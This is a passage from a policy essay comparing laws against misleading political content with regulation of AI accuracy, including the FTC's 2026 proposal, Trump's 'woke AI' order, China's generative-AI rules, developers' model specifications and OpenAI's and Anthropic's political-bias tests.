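The state law also does not require anyone to show that an advertisement was likely to cause serious harm or change an election result, the kind of prediction that caused so much trouble in Australia's 2024 bill and in California. The commissioner compares a claim with the facts, and the party that made the claim is there to defend it. People can examine a hundred or so complaints one by one, which no platform can do with millions of posts. Because each major party expects to be the complainant next time, both have a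 reason to keep the commissioner in this role.

In 1995 South Australia's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. A Labor advertisement had said that the Liberals would close any school with fewer than 300 pupils, but the Liberals' spokesman had said they would not be looking at schools of that size. The judges thought the restriction was proportionate to its aim of keeping factual claims accurate. The offence doesn't require proof that the advertiser knew the claim was false, although an honest and reasonable mistake is a defence. A court in Ontario, by contrast, struck down a Canadian election offence because it didn't require knowledge that the statement was false. But that offence carried a possible prison term, while a South Australian case normally ends in a retraction. Australia's High Court has never ruled on the state law, and it has revised its test for restrictions on political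 speech several times since 1995.

A law can also be too narrow to work. New Zealand's law punishes only statements that the speaker knows to be false, and only if they are made on election day or in the two days before it. Ng cites research that found the law had no effect.

Even South Australia's law leaves parties a lot of freedom in what they can say. Labor could have accurately said in its advertisement that ramping had been almost twice as bad four months earlier. Mark Fletcher told the ACT Legislative Assembly that such laws push parties towards opinions and predictions that nobody can check. The ruling on energy bills shows that the line between fact and prediction is also unclear, because the claim was about future savings from a policy. The law doesn't define "advertisement" either, so parties and the commission argue about which social media posts it covers.

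Other states have been slow to follow. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports that a petition with more than 31,500 signatures forced a debate in New South Wales, but neither major party committed to a law. The electoral commissioners of Victoria and New South Wales told Ng that they did not want the job, because they might lose their reputation for neutrality and be distracted from running elections.

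### The Southport riots

A law on campaign advertisements would not have applied to the most serious recent case in Britain. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, accounts on X gave the attacker a false, Muslim-sounding name and called him an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Cardiff. The next day the police said the name was wrong, but that evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Riots followed in many other towns, and rioters tried to burn hotels that housed asylum seekers.

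For defenders of legal action, this is close to an ideal case because the claim was simple and false, the police knew it was false, and the danger was immediate. In *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, published in July 2025, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X in under two weeks. An impression is one display of a post, so one person can account for many. The committee blamed business models that reward engaging content whether or not it is true. It concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if fully in force, and it wanted platforms to demote fact-checked misinformation that could cause significant harm.

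It is harder to say how far the false name caused the riots. A judge allowed the press to identify the attacker on 1 August, but some of the worst violence came the following weekend, when his real name was already public. The rumour may have started unrest that a correction could no longer stop, or many rioters may have been angry about immigration whatever the attacker's name was. Britain's police inspectorate pointed to deprivation, migration policy and falling trust in the police as well as to social media. Another Commons committee criticised the shortage of official information in the first days, which left room for rumours. Earlier disclosure might have helped more than any duty on platforms, and it would not have restricted anyone's speech.

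### How many people see falsehoods

Southport is also unusual. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who already want it. Budak and colleagues also thought that commentators exaggerate the role of algorithms, and that social media is not the main cause of problems such as polarisation.

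*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) is a study of more than 660,000 Twitter accounts, matched to American voter records and followed during the 2020 election. About 2,100 of these people, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. They reached about 5% of the registered voters on the platform.

These findings weaken the case for a broad law, which would burden everybody's speech to deal with the habits of a few. They don't show that the harm is small, because a riot needs only a few hundred people in one place, and an average over a whole population doesn't measure what such a small group does. Budak and colleagues recommended holding platforms accountable for exposure in the extreme groups, and asked for more data from countries outside North America and western Europe, where the harms may be worse. Their advice fits a duty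 concerning platforms' systems much better than a duty to remove false posts wherever they appear.

### Accurate but misleading content

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, 2024) raises a more awkward problem for any law that targets falsehood. It examines how much such content reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

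The researchers first ran survey experiments with a total of 18,725 people to measure how vaccine headlines changed their stated intention to get vaccinated. The more strongly a headline suggested that vaccines were harmful to health, the more it lowered that intention, and this mattered more than whether the headline was true. They then used ratings from ordinary people and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of people who saw it.

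Links that fact-checkers flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged links that encouraged doubt lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One of the most popular unflagged links was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. Nearly 55 million people saw it, more than six times the views of all flagged links combined.

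The estimate has several weaknesses. It measures intentions to get vaccinated rather than vaccinations, and it relies on headlines having the same effect on Facebook as in a survey. Facebook was also demoting flagged links at the time, which may partly explain their small audience, so a defender of the law could fairly say that the falsehoods did little damage because somebody acted against them. But these weaknesses could not easily account for a 46-fold gap, and most of the estimated harm came from material that no fact-checker had called false.

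The *Tribune* story was accurate, but it misled readers because they had no way to tell whether one death was surprising. Suppose 0.4% of people of a certain age die in any year. If a million of them are vaccinated, about 150 will die from unrelated causes within the next two weeks. A newspaper can report each of those deaths truthfully and still leave readers with a badly exaggerated idea of the risk.

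South Australia's test would allow such a story even in an advertisement, because the story isn't inaccurate. Australia's 2024 bill covered "misleading" information, but it exempted professional news, so it would have missed the *Tribune* too. Removing the exemption would not solve the problem, because the first true reports of a real side effect look just like true reports of a coincidence. In the spring of 2021, doctors reported rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, and regulators soon accepted that the vaccine could cause them. A rule strong enough to suppress true reports of coincidences would have suppressed those doctors' reports too, when patients and other doctors most needed to hear them.

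### Evidence and consensus in AI answers

This view means that AI models should follow the weight of the evidence and expert consensus, even if a political party rejects them. A model asked whether fraud decided the 2020 US election should say no and explain what the courts and recounts found. Giving equal space to each party's position would mislead readers even if every sentence were accurate.

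Official policy can look like expert consensus even when experts disagree. In 2021, Australian and British advisers disagreed about vaccinating healthy 13-year-olds, so a model had no consensus to follow and should have reported both positions and why they differed. Agreement deserves more trust if independent bodies reached it separately, from evidence that others can inspect. A model can also tell users how strong the agreement is and how recent the evidence is, so that a later revision doesn't look like deceit. This partly answers Mill's objection, since users remain free to dispute the answer and look elsewhere.

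Some evidence suggests that people who reject a consensus will listen to a model that defends it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand instructed GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers chose the model's goal, and a developer with worse judgement or motives could choose a different one.

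A model can also handle accurate but misleading material better than a classifier, because it can supply what is missing, while a classifier can only pass or suppress the whole story. Someone who asks whether a healthy doctor died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine should hear that one did, and also how many unvaccinated people of that age die in any two-week period.

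## The view that government should require AI to be accurate and neutral

If a few companies can shape the answers that millions of people get from AI, the state could require those answers to be accurate and politically neutral. The Trump administration has acted on this view, first when buying AI models and then when regulating the companies that sell them.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order restricting which language models federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies that can distort a model's output. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini had produced such images in early 2024, and Google admitted the mistake and paused the feature.

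Federal agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and, in the words of the White House text, "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI". According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output.

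These are mostly sensible rules for answering questions. A truth-seeking model would answer that fraud did not decide the 2020 election and would give a range of estimates of how many lives lockdowns saved. A neutral model would not advise users whether to support voter identification.

The order lists particular ideas as ideological, among them "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but some of these have factual content. Economists sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers and found that applicants with distinctively Black names heard back about two percentage points less often. A truthful model has to report this if a user asks whether employers discriminate. If it adds that some researchers call the pattern systemic racism, an official could judge the answer either accurate or ideological. Tech Policy Press's *Trump’s Order Against Woke AI Will Create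 Real Harm* argues that the order redefines neutrality "through a political lens" instead of achieving it.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on 11 December 2025 telling agencies how to apply the principles. It gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and made compliance a condition of new contracts for language models. Agencies collect documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable-use policy and a technical summary of the model. They also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles, but they don't have to check answers one by one. They can ask vendors for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests, but the order discourages them from demanding a model's internal numerical weights.

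A government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups that oppose the administration's later proposal, accept that the order may well be lawful as a purchasing rule. They also note that Trump said in the same order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately.

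### From purchasing to consumer protection

On the day the budget office issued its memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is aimed mainly at state AI laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal consumer protection law it enforces overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which it said could "force AI models to produce false results".

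Colorado's 2024 Act imposed broad duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including results that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed that version by the time the FTC responded to the order. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must document their tools, and businesses that use them must notify the people affected. If a tool contributes to discrimination that state law already forbids, the new law divides the blame between the developer and the business using it. The developer is responsible only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for.

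The FTC (2026) released its proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote. The commission has five seats, but Trump had dismissed both Democratic members in 2025. Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

### How the FTC's theory works

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC normally has to show that a representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer does.

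Suppose a company uses a hidden system prompt to instruct its chatbot to play down the costs of a carbon tax, and a user asks how much such a tax would raise petrol prices. The FTC would start from what the user expects. Its premise, as quoted by Arnold & Porter, is that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", output that faithfully serves the aims users state or expect. By selling the chatbot as a useful source of answers, the company has led the user to expect the chatbot's best estimate, even if it never advertised the chatbot as neutral.

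The hidden prompt serves an aim that the user didn't request and wouldn't expect, so the practice is likely to mislead. The FTC also considers it likely to be material, because customers may pay for a product that gives worse answers by design, according to *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a summary by another law firm, Spencer Fane. The company did wrong by concealing its aim, so an answer made up entirely of true statements could still break the rule if the company had secretly instructed the chatbot to leave out inconvenient ones.

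Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the FTC's position that steering an AI's answers can be deceptive even if the company does it to comply with a state law. The FTC adds that federal law would preempt, or override, a state law requiring deception.

The company could avoid liability by telling users that its chatbot favours carbon taxes. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough. A chatbot that departed further from users' expectations would need a more prominent and persistent notice.

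If the chatbot gave a wrong price because it hallucinated, or made something up, the FTC would treat that as an ordinary error, not deception, unless the company had misrepresented how often such errors happen. The FTC also accepts that models balance accuracy with aims such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

As far as is publicly known, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force as a final policy. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the official record still described it as a proposal with no effective date. No final version, enforcement case or lawsuit has become public since then. American courts generally review only final agency decisions, so opponents may have nothing to challenge yet.

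### The case for regulating hidden steering

Each chatbot user sees only a private reply, unlike newspaper readers, who can compare one paper's front page with a rival's. The company that runs the chatbot can change its replies to everyone by editing the system prompt.

The best examples come from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the FTC's proposal. They list several episodes involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. That November it told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. People noticed these episodes because the answers were absurd. A small, consistent slant in answers about taxes or immigration would be much harder to detect.

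Markets work badly when customers can't tell, even after using a product, whether it did what the seller promised. This is a standard reason for consumer protection law, and it applies well to political slant. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Many of those answers are presumably about everyday tasks, so the figure doesn't show how carefully people treat political answers. But researchers have shown that a model instructed to argue against conspiracy theories can durably change people's beliefs, and a company could instruct its model to pursue a worse goal.

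*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as more people rely on them for information and advice. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect users against companies. Unlike an outright ban, the FTC's approach would let a developer sell an openly conservative or progressive model.

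The FTC has dealt with false claims about AI before. Sayyed (2026), in partly favourable comments, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and lists recent cases. In one, Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but tests found it was only 53% accurate on general text. The FTC could prove the claim false by running the tool on documents whose authorship was known.

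### The First Amendment and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The laws' sponsors said the platforms were suppressing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. It also said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and ranks posts, and that a government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech.

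Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF extend this reasoning to AI. Developers choose training data, raters and prompts, much as a platform chooses which posts to promote. An official can't judge whether the result is accurate without examining the model's output, so the rule depends on the content of speech. The FTC's examples of distortion, such as correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", come from one side of a political argument, which suggests that the rule also discriminates by viewpoint. The groups compare the rule to an agency requiring any newspaper that put ideology before accuracy to change its practices or print a disclaimer.

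*Moody* does not settle the matter because it concerned companies arranging posts that people had written, whereas a language model composes new text. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the decisions to an AI system. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

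But these doubts help the FTC less than they seem to, because the FTC exempts accidental errors and targets deliberate steering. The case for treating a model's output as the developer's speech is strongest when a person has decided what the model should express.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply would be strong if a company had falsely said its prompt contained no political instructions, but much weaker if the company had only implied that its AI would give the best possible answer. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a think tank, says the FTC couldn't regulate bias in AI any more than in "encyclopedias or cable news", because nobody can verify such promises objectively. When campaigners complained in 2004 that Fox News was not "fair and balanced", the FTC's chairman replied that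 the agency couldn't assess the slogan without judging the news itself.

Allowing companies to use a disclaimer doesn't fully solve the problem either. A company that deliberately built a partisan model can honestly label it, but one that believes its model is accurate would have to admit to a bias it denies or risk an FTC lawsuit.

### Accuracy according to whom

The FTC's theory requires a truthful baseline that a company has departed from. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI. Learning to predict text doesn't make a model truthful. Developers steer the model to make it a useful source of answers, so there is no earlier, truthful version to restore.

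A regulator could still compare answers with the evidence, but it would belong to a government with positions of its own. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote a 2025 White House memorandum stating that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official, "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Krebs was right, so an official who adopted the White House's view could call a developer ideological for training its model to give the correct answer. The groups also cite the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which now says the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and found that the best evidence supports that statement.

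The groups say they would object just as strongly if a future commission used the same power to penalise models for their output on climate science. Their colleagues Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

They also predict uneven enforcement. The FTC took no action against xAI over Grok, while Trump publicly called Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. The Anthropic dispute is weak evidence about the FTC, since it was about military use of AI and other parts of government pursued it. The FTC's inaction on Grok is more relevant, though the Grok episodes happened before the FTC proposed its theory. An agency can also influence companies without bringing a case, because an investigation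 is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

### Colorado and the meaning of "accurate"

Colorado's new law is an odd target for people worried about political slant in chatbots. It concerns decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, which a general chatbot doesn't make when it answers questions about an election. It also doesn't specify what a chatbot should say.

The FTC is concerned that a developer that may be liable for discriminatory results, but not for inaccurate ones, has a reason to accept some loss of accuracy. Similar incentives lead platforms to over-remove posts, and the concern should be taken just as seriously here. How much it matters depends on what the tool is supposed to be accurate about. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked women down. Correcting that fault may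 make the tool worse at predicting whom managers used to hire but better at predicting who would do the job well. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the consumer law centre NCLC objects to the FTC's assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

Accuracy and fairness can conflict. If two groups of borrowers default at different rates, a lender that approves equal shares of each will usually predict defaults less accurately. A legislature may think fairness is worth that loss of accuracy. This is a decision about values, and the FTC can't settle it by calling one choice accurate.

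*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy group, also applies the FTC's test but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so a company that ignored Colorado's rules would be more likely to mislead them than one that complied. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

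The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is the weakest part of the proposal. A policy statement describes how an agency plans to enforce the law and creates no new duties. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the federal communications regulator tried to enforce its policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast, and lost in 2010 because such statements confer no authority. Congress could override state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on them from a bill.

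Opposition also comes from groups that don't favour state regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) that differing state laws burden interstate commerce, and wants Congress to set a national framework, but it rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The libertarian Cato Institute compares the proposal with the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple that Apple News might be deceiving users through its choice of articles. ICLE, a law and economics centre, wants the FTC to revise the proposal substantially before finalising it, partly because the proposal largely avoids the question of when AI output is protected speech. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that the FTC didn't identify a single deceived consumer.

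### Disclosure without a verdict

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF propose a narrower remedy, requiring companies to publish facts about their models, such as training data sources and system prompts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. A system prompt is an existing document, so a company can publish it without having to characterise its own beliefs, and anyone can read it without first deciding what the right answers are.

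This answers much of the supporters' case because it deals with secrecy directly. Publication would probably have exposed the change to Grok's prompt quickly, and xAI began publishing its prompts after that episode. But a developer can also bias a model through its choice of training data or raters, and the prompt wouldn't show it. To detect that bias, outsiders would have to test the model's answers, and they would need a standard for judging them.

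### China's rules for generative AI

China already regulates both the accuracy and the political content of generative AI. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban false and harmful information, as well as content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Providers must also improve the accuracy of their output and the truthfulness and objectivity of their training data. An earlier draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, a duty developers can meet.

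In China, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate sample that includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

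Chinese chatbots generally follow official values when those conflict with the truth. They commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated about four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre had an interest in that result, but anyone can easily reproduce the refusals.

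Trump's purchasing order and the Chinese rules both combine a requirement of truthfulness with an official view of acceptable ideology, and both leave officials to decide what to do when the two conflict. A developer that wants approval therefore has a reason to avoid any answer that might offend those officials.

In other respects, the American and Chinese approaches differ. China's rules cover every service offered to the public, and a company can't escape them by telling users that its model's answers depart from the party line. The American order covers only what agencies buy, and the FTC's proposal would let a company keep a slant that it disclosed. American companies can also sue the government before independent judges, and dozens of organisations told the FTC, without risking punishment, that its proposal was unlawful. These protections come mostly from the courts and the constitution,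 not from the proposal.

### The FTC's proposal and the Australian bill

Australia's misinformation bill of 2024 and the FTC's proposal give similar answers to some of the four questions about legitimacy.

| Question | Australia's 2024 bill | The FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What standard? | Content "reasonably verifiable" as false or misleading, and likely to contribute to serious harm | Output steered towards an aim that users don't expect and the company hasn't clearly disclosed |
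| Who applies it? | Platforms, then the media regulator, then courts | Developers, then the FTC, then courts |
| What procedure? | Codes and standards written in advance under a new statute | Investigations case by case under a general ban on deception from 1938 |
| What appeal? | Users could complain to the platform; companies could contest penalties in court | Companies can contest a case in court; users have no route of their own |

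The FTC's standard covers only deliberate steering, while the Australian bill also covered honest mistakes. But the bill required a risk of serious harm and exempted professional news and satire, while the FTC would need to show only that the steering mattered to consumers.

The question of who decides is a bigger problem for the FTC's policy than for the Australian bill. Neither regulator was free of politics, but a president told the FTC in advance to explain why certain state laws must give way, and no member of the opposing party took part in the vote. The FTC's procedure also has fewer checks. Australians saw two drafts of their bill over more than a year, and their elected representatives could reject it. The FTC allowed about a month for comments on a policy that needs no vote in Congress.

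The sponsors come from opposite political sides. A centre-left government introduced Australia's bill, and conservatives attacked it as censorship. Trump, on his first day back in office in 2025, signed an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. His supporters can fairly say that the FTC would regulate a company's product, not citizens' posts. Yet both schemes need someone to decide which answers are accurate. In September 2021, a developer might have told its model to give both the Australian and the British advice on vaccinating healthy 13-year-olds. A regulator that equated accuracy with its own government's advice could have called this a distortion, while one that considered the disagreement between experts would have called it accurate.

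The FTC could avoid that judgement in some cases. If investigators find a hidden prompt telling a chatbot to play down the costs of a carbon tax, and the company has told customers that it gives no such instructions, the FTC can prove deception without calculating the tax's true effect on petrol prices. But if the only evidence is that the chatbot's answers seem slanted, the FTC has to decide what an unslanted answer would have been.

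## The view that developers should set and publish the standard

If a user asks a chatbot whether fraud decided the 2020 election, its developer can't stay neutral, because even a refusal treats a settled question as too delicate to answer. Some people conclude that the developer should set the standard of truth itself, publish it, and let users judge the result.

This view fits with holding companies responsible for their products, as when Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a false statement by its chatbot. Developers also have a better answer than regulators do to Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", because their users can leave. Somebody who distrusts ChatGPT can switch to Claude, Gemini or Grok, but a publisher in Singapore has to print a correction ordered by a minister even if they reject it.

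Published rules are supposed to inform that choice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public standard helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". If a model won't discuss the risks of a vaccine, for example, users can check whether the company's rules forbid such refusals, in which case they can report a fault, or require them, in which case they have a reason to switch to another model. Publishing the rules also makes it harder for a company to change its policy unnoticed.

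### What the companies' rules require

In the October 2025 version of its model specification, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to treat factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, a model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and competing views without taking a stance. It should not resort to "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view, or change the facts to suit a user's opinions. OpenAI also counted refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "a form of agenda".

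OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The model should still answer objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

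Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it.

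xAI, now part of SpaceX, says it wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". The rules it has published for Grok are mostly system prompts, which are far shorter than the other two companies' documents. A prompt from July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a dispute and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. OpenAI and Anthropic want the truth as well, and they have at least written down some of what a model should do when people disagree about it.

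All these rules leave a large gap, because they may not apply to products that other companies build on the same models. OpenAI's 2025 text gives the example of a business that instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether the model supports it then gets a flat "No", and OpenAI admits that this user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI promises not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) notes that businesses using its models through its programming interface don't have to follow its political standards. People using another company's app therefore can't learn much from the developer's rules about the answers they will get.

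### The three questions under these rules

The OpenAI and Anthropic texts both suggest that an AI asked whether the election was stolen should plainly say no. But each illustrates its rule for clear evidence with the shape of the Earth, which no major party disputes. Someone at each company therefore has to decide that the rule also covers the election.

That decision matters because OpenAI's 2025 text has another rule for topics with multiple perspectives, which is to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". On most scientific questions, the most widely accepted view is also the best supported, but for years about three in ten Americans told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately, despite the strong evidence that he had. A model that classes the election as a factual question will reject the fraud claim, but if it classes the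 election as a topic with several perspectives, the rule could justify giving that claim a good deal of space.

Grok's instructions from July 2025 raise a similar problem. They told the model to distrust only "subjective" viewpoints in the media, so it would have to decide whether a newspaper is being subjective when it calls the fraud claims baseless.

On deaths during lockdowns, all three companies' rules favour giving a range of estimates but don't settle which ones to include. In 2020, Flaxman and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that lockdowns and other measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. They compared actual deaths with a model in which people did not change their behaviour. In 2022, the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke reviewed other studies and concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths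 by only 0.2% on average in the spring of 2020. Critics objected to how the review chose and weighted studies. A model could present these as two reasonable estimates, or as a leading journal's result and a disputed working paper. The companies' rules don't clearly exclude either answer, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

On voter identification, a model following the OpenAI or Anthropic rules should describe the arguments without recommending a vote. Both companies also tell their models to avoid loaded terms, so the model has to be careful with phrases like "election integrity", which supporters use, and "voter suppression", which opponents use. The rules give little help in deciding which factual claims to check.

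Developers can't remove all of these choices by writing longer documents. Anthropic has published research on conflicts between a specification's principles, such as when a business asks for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. Commercial success and fairness are both legitimate aims, so a model has to trade one off against the other. OpenAI similarly says that a model won't learn which ethical trade-offs to make by becoming more intelligent.

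### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI published its test for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On one topic, the charged liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart describes the country as "being invaded".

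GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the ideal sample answers that OpenAI wrote scored above zero. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

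OpenAI also applied the grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, and most people use ChatGPT for things like email and homework, so the share among political answers must be higher. ChatGPT was also receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day at the time, so 0.01% would be about 250,000 responses a day.

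An article on the test, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly measures whether the model behaves as if it had opinions. This is a little harsh, because the five faults amount to a working definition, but none of them is factual error. The fourth depends on a prior judgement about which views are legitimate, and an OpenAI model makes that judgement when it grades other OpenAI models.

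Anthropic released its own test a month later, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The federal purchasing order of July 2025 had already made neutrality a condition of government sales, so officials may have some influence over a developer's private standard.

Anthropic's test measures even-handedness, which means answering requests from opposing political sides equally well and equally willingly. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay defending Democratic health policy and one defending Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model fails a pair if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

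| Model | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four scores as roughly equal. It found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to testing it without one. The test covered mostly American politics and used only single questions rather than long conversations.

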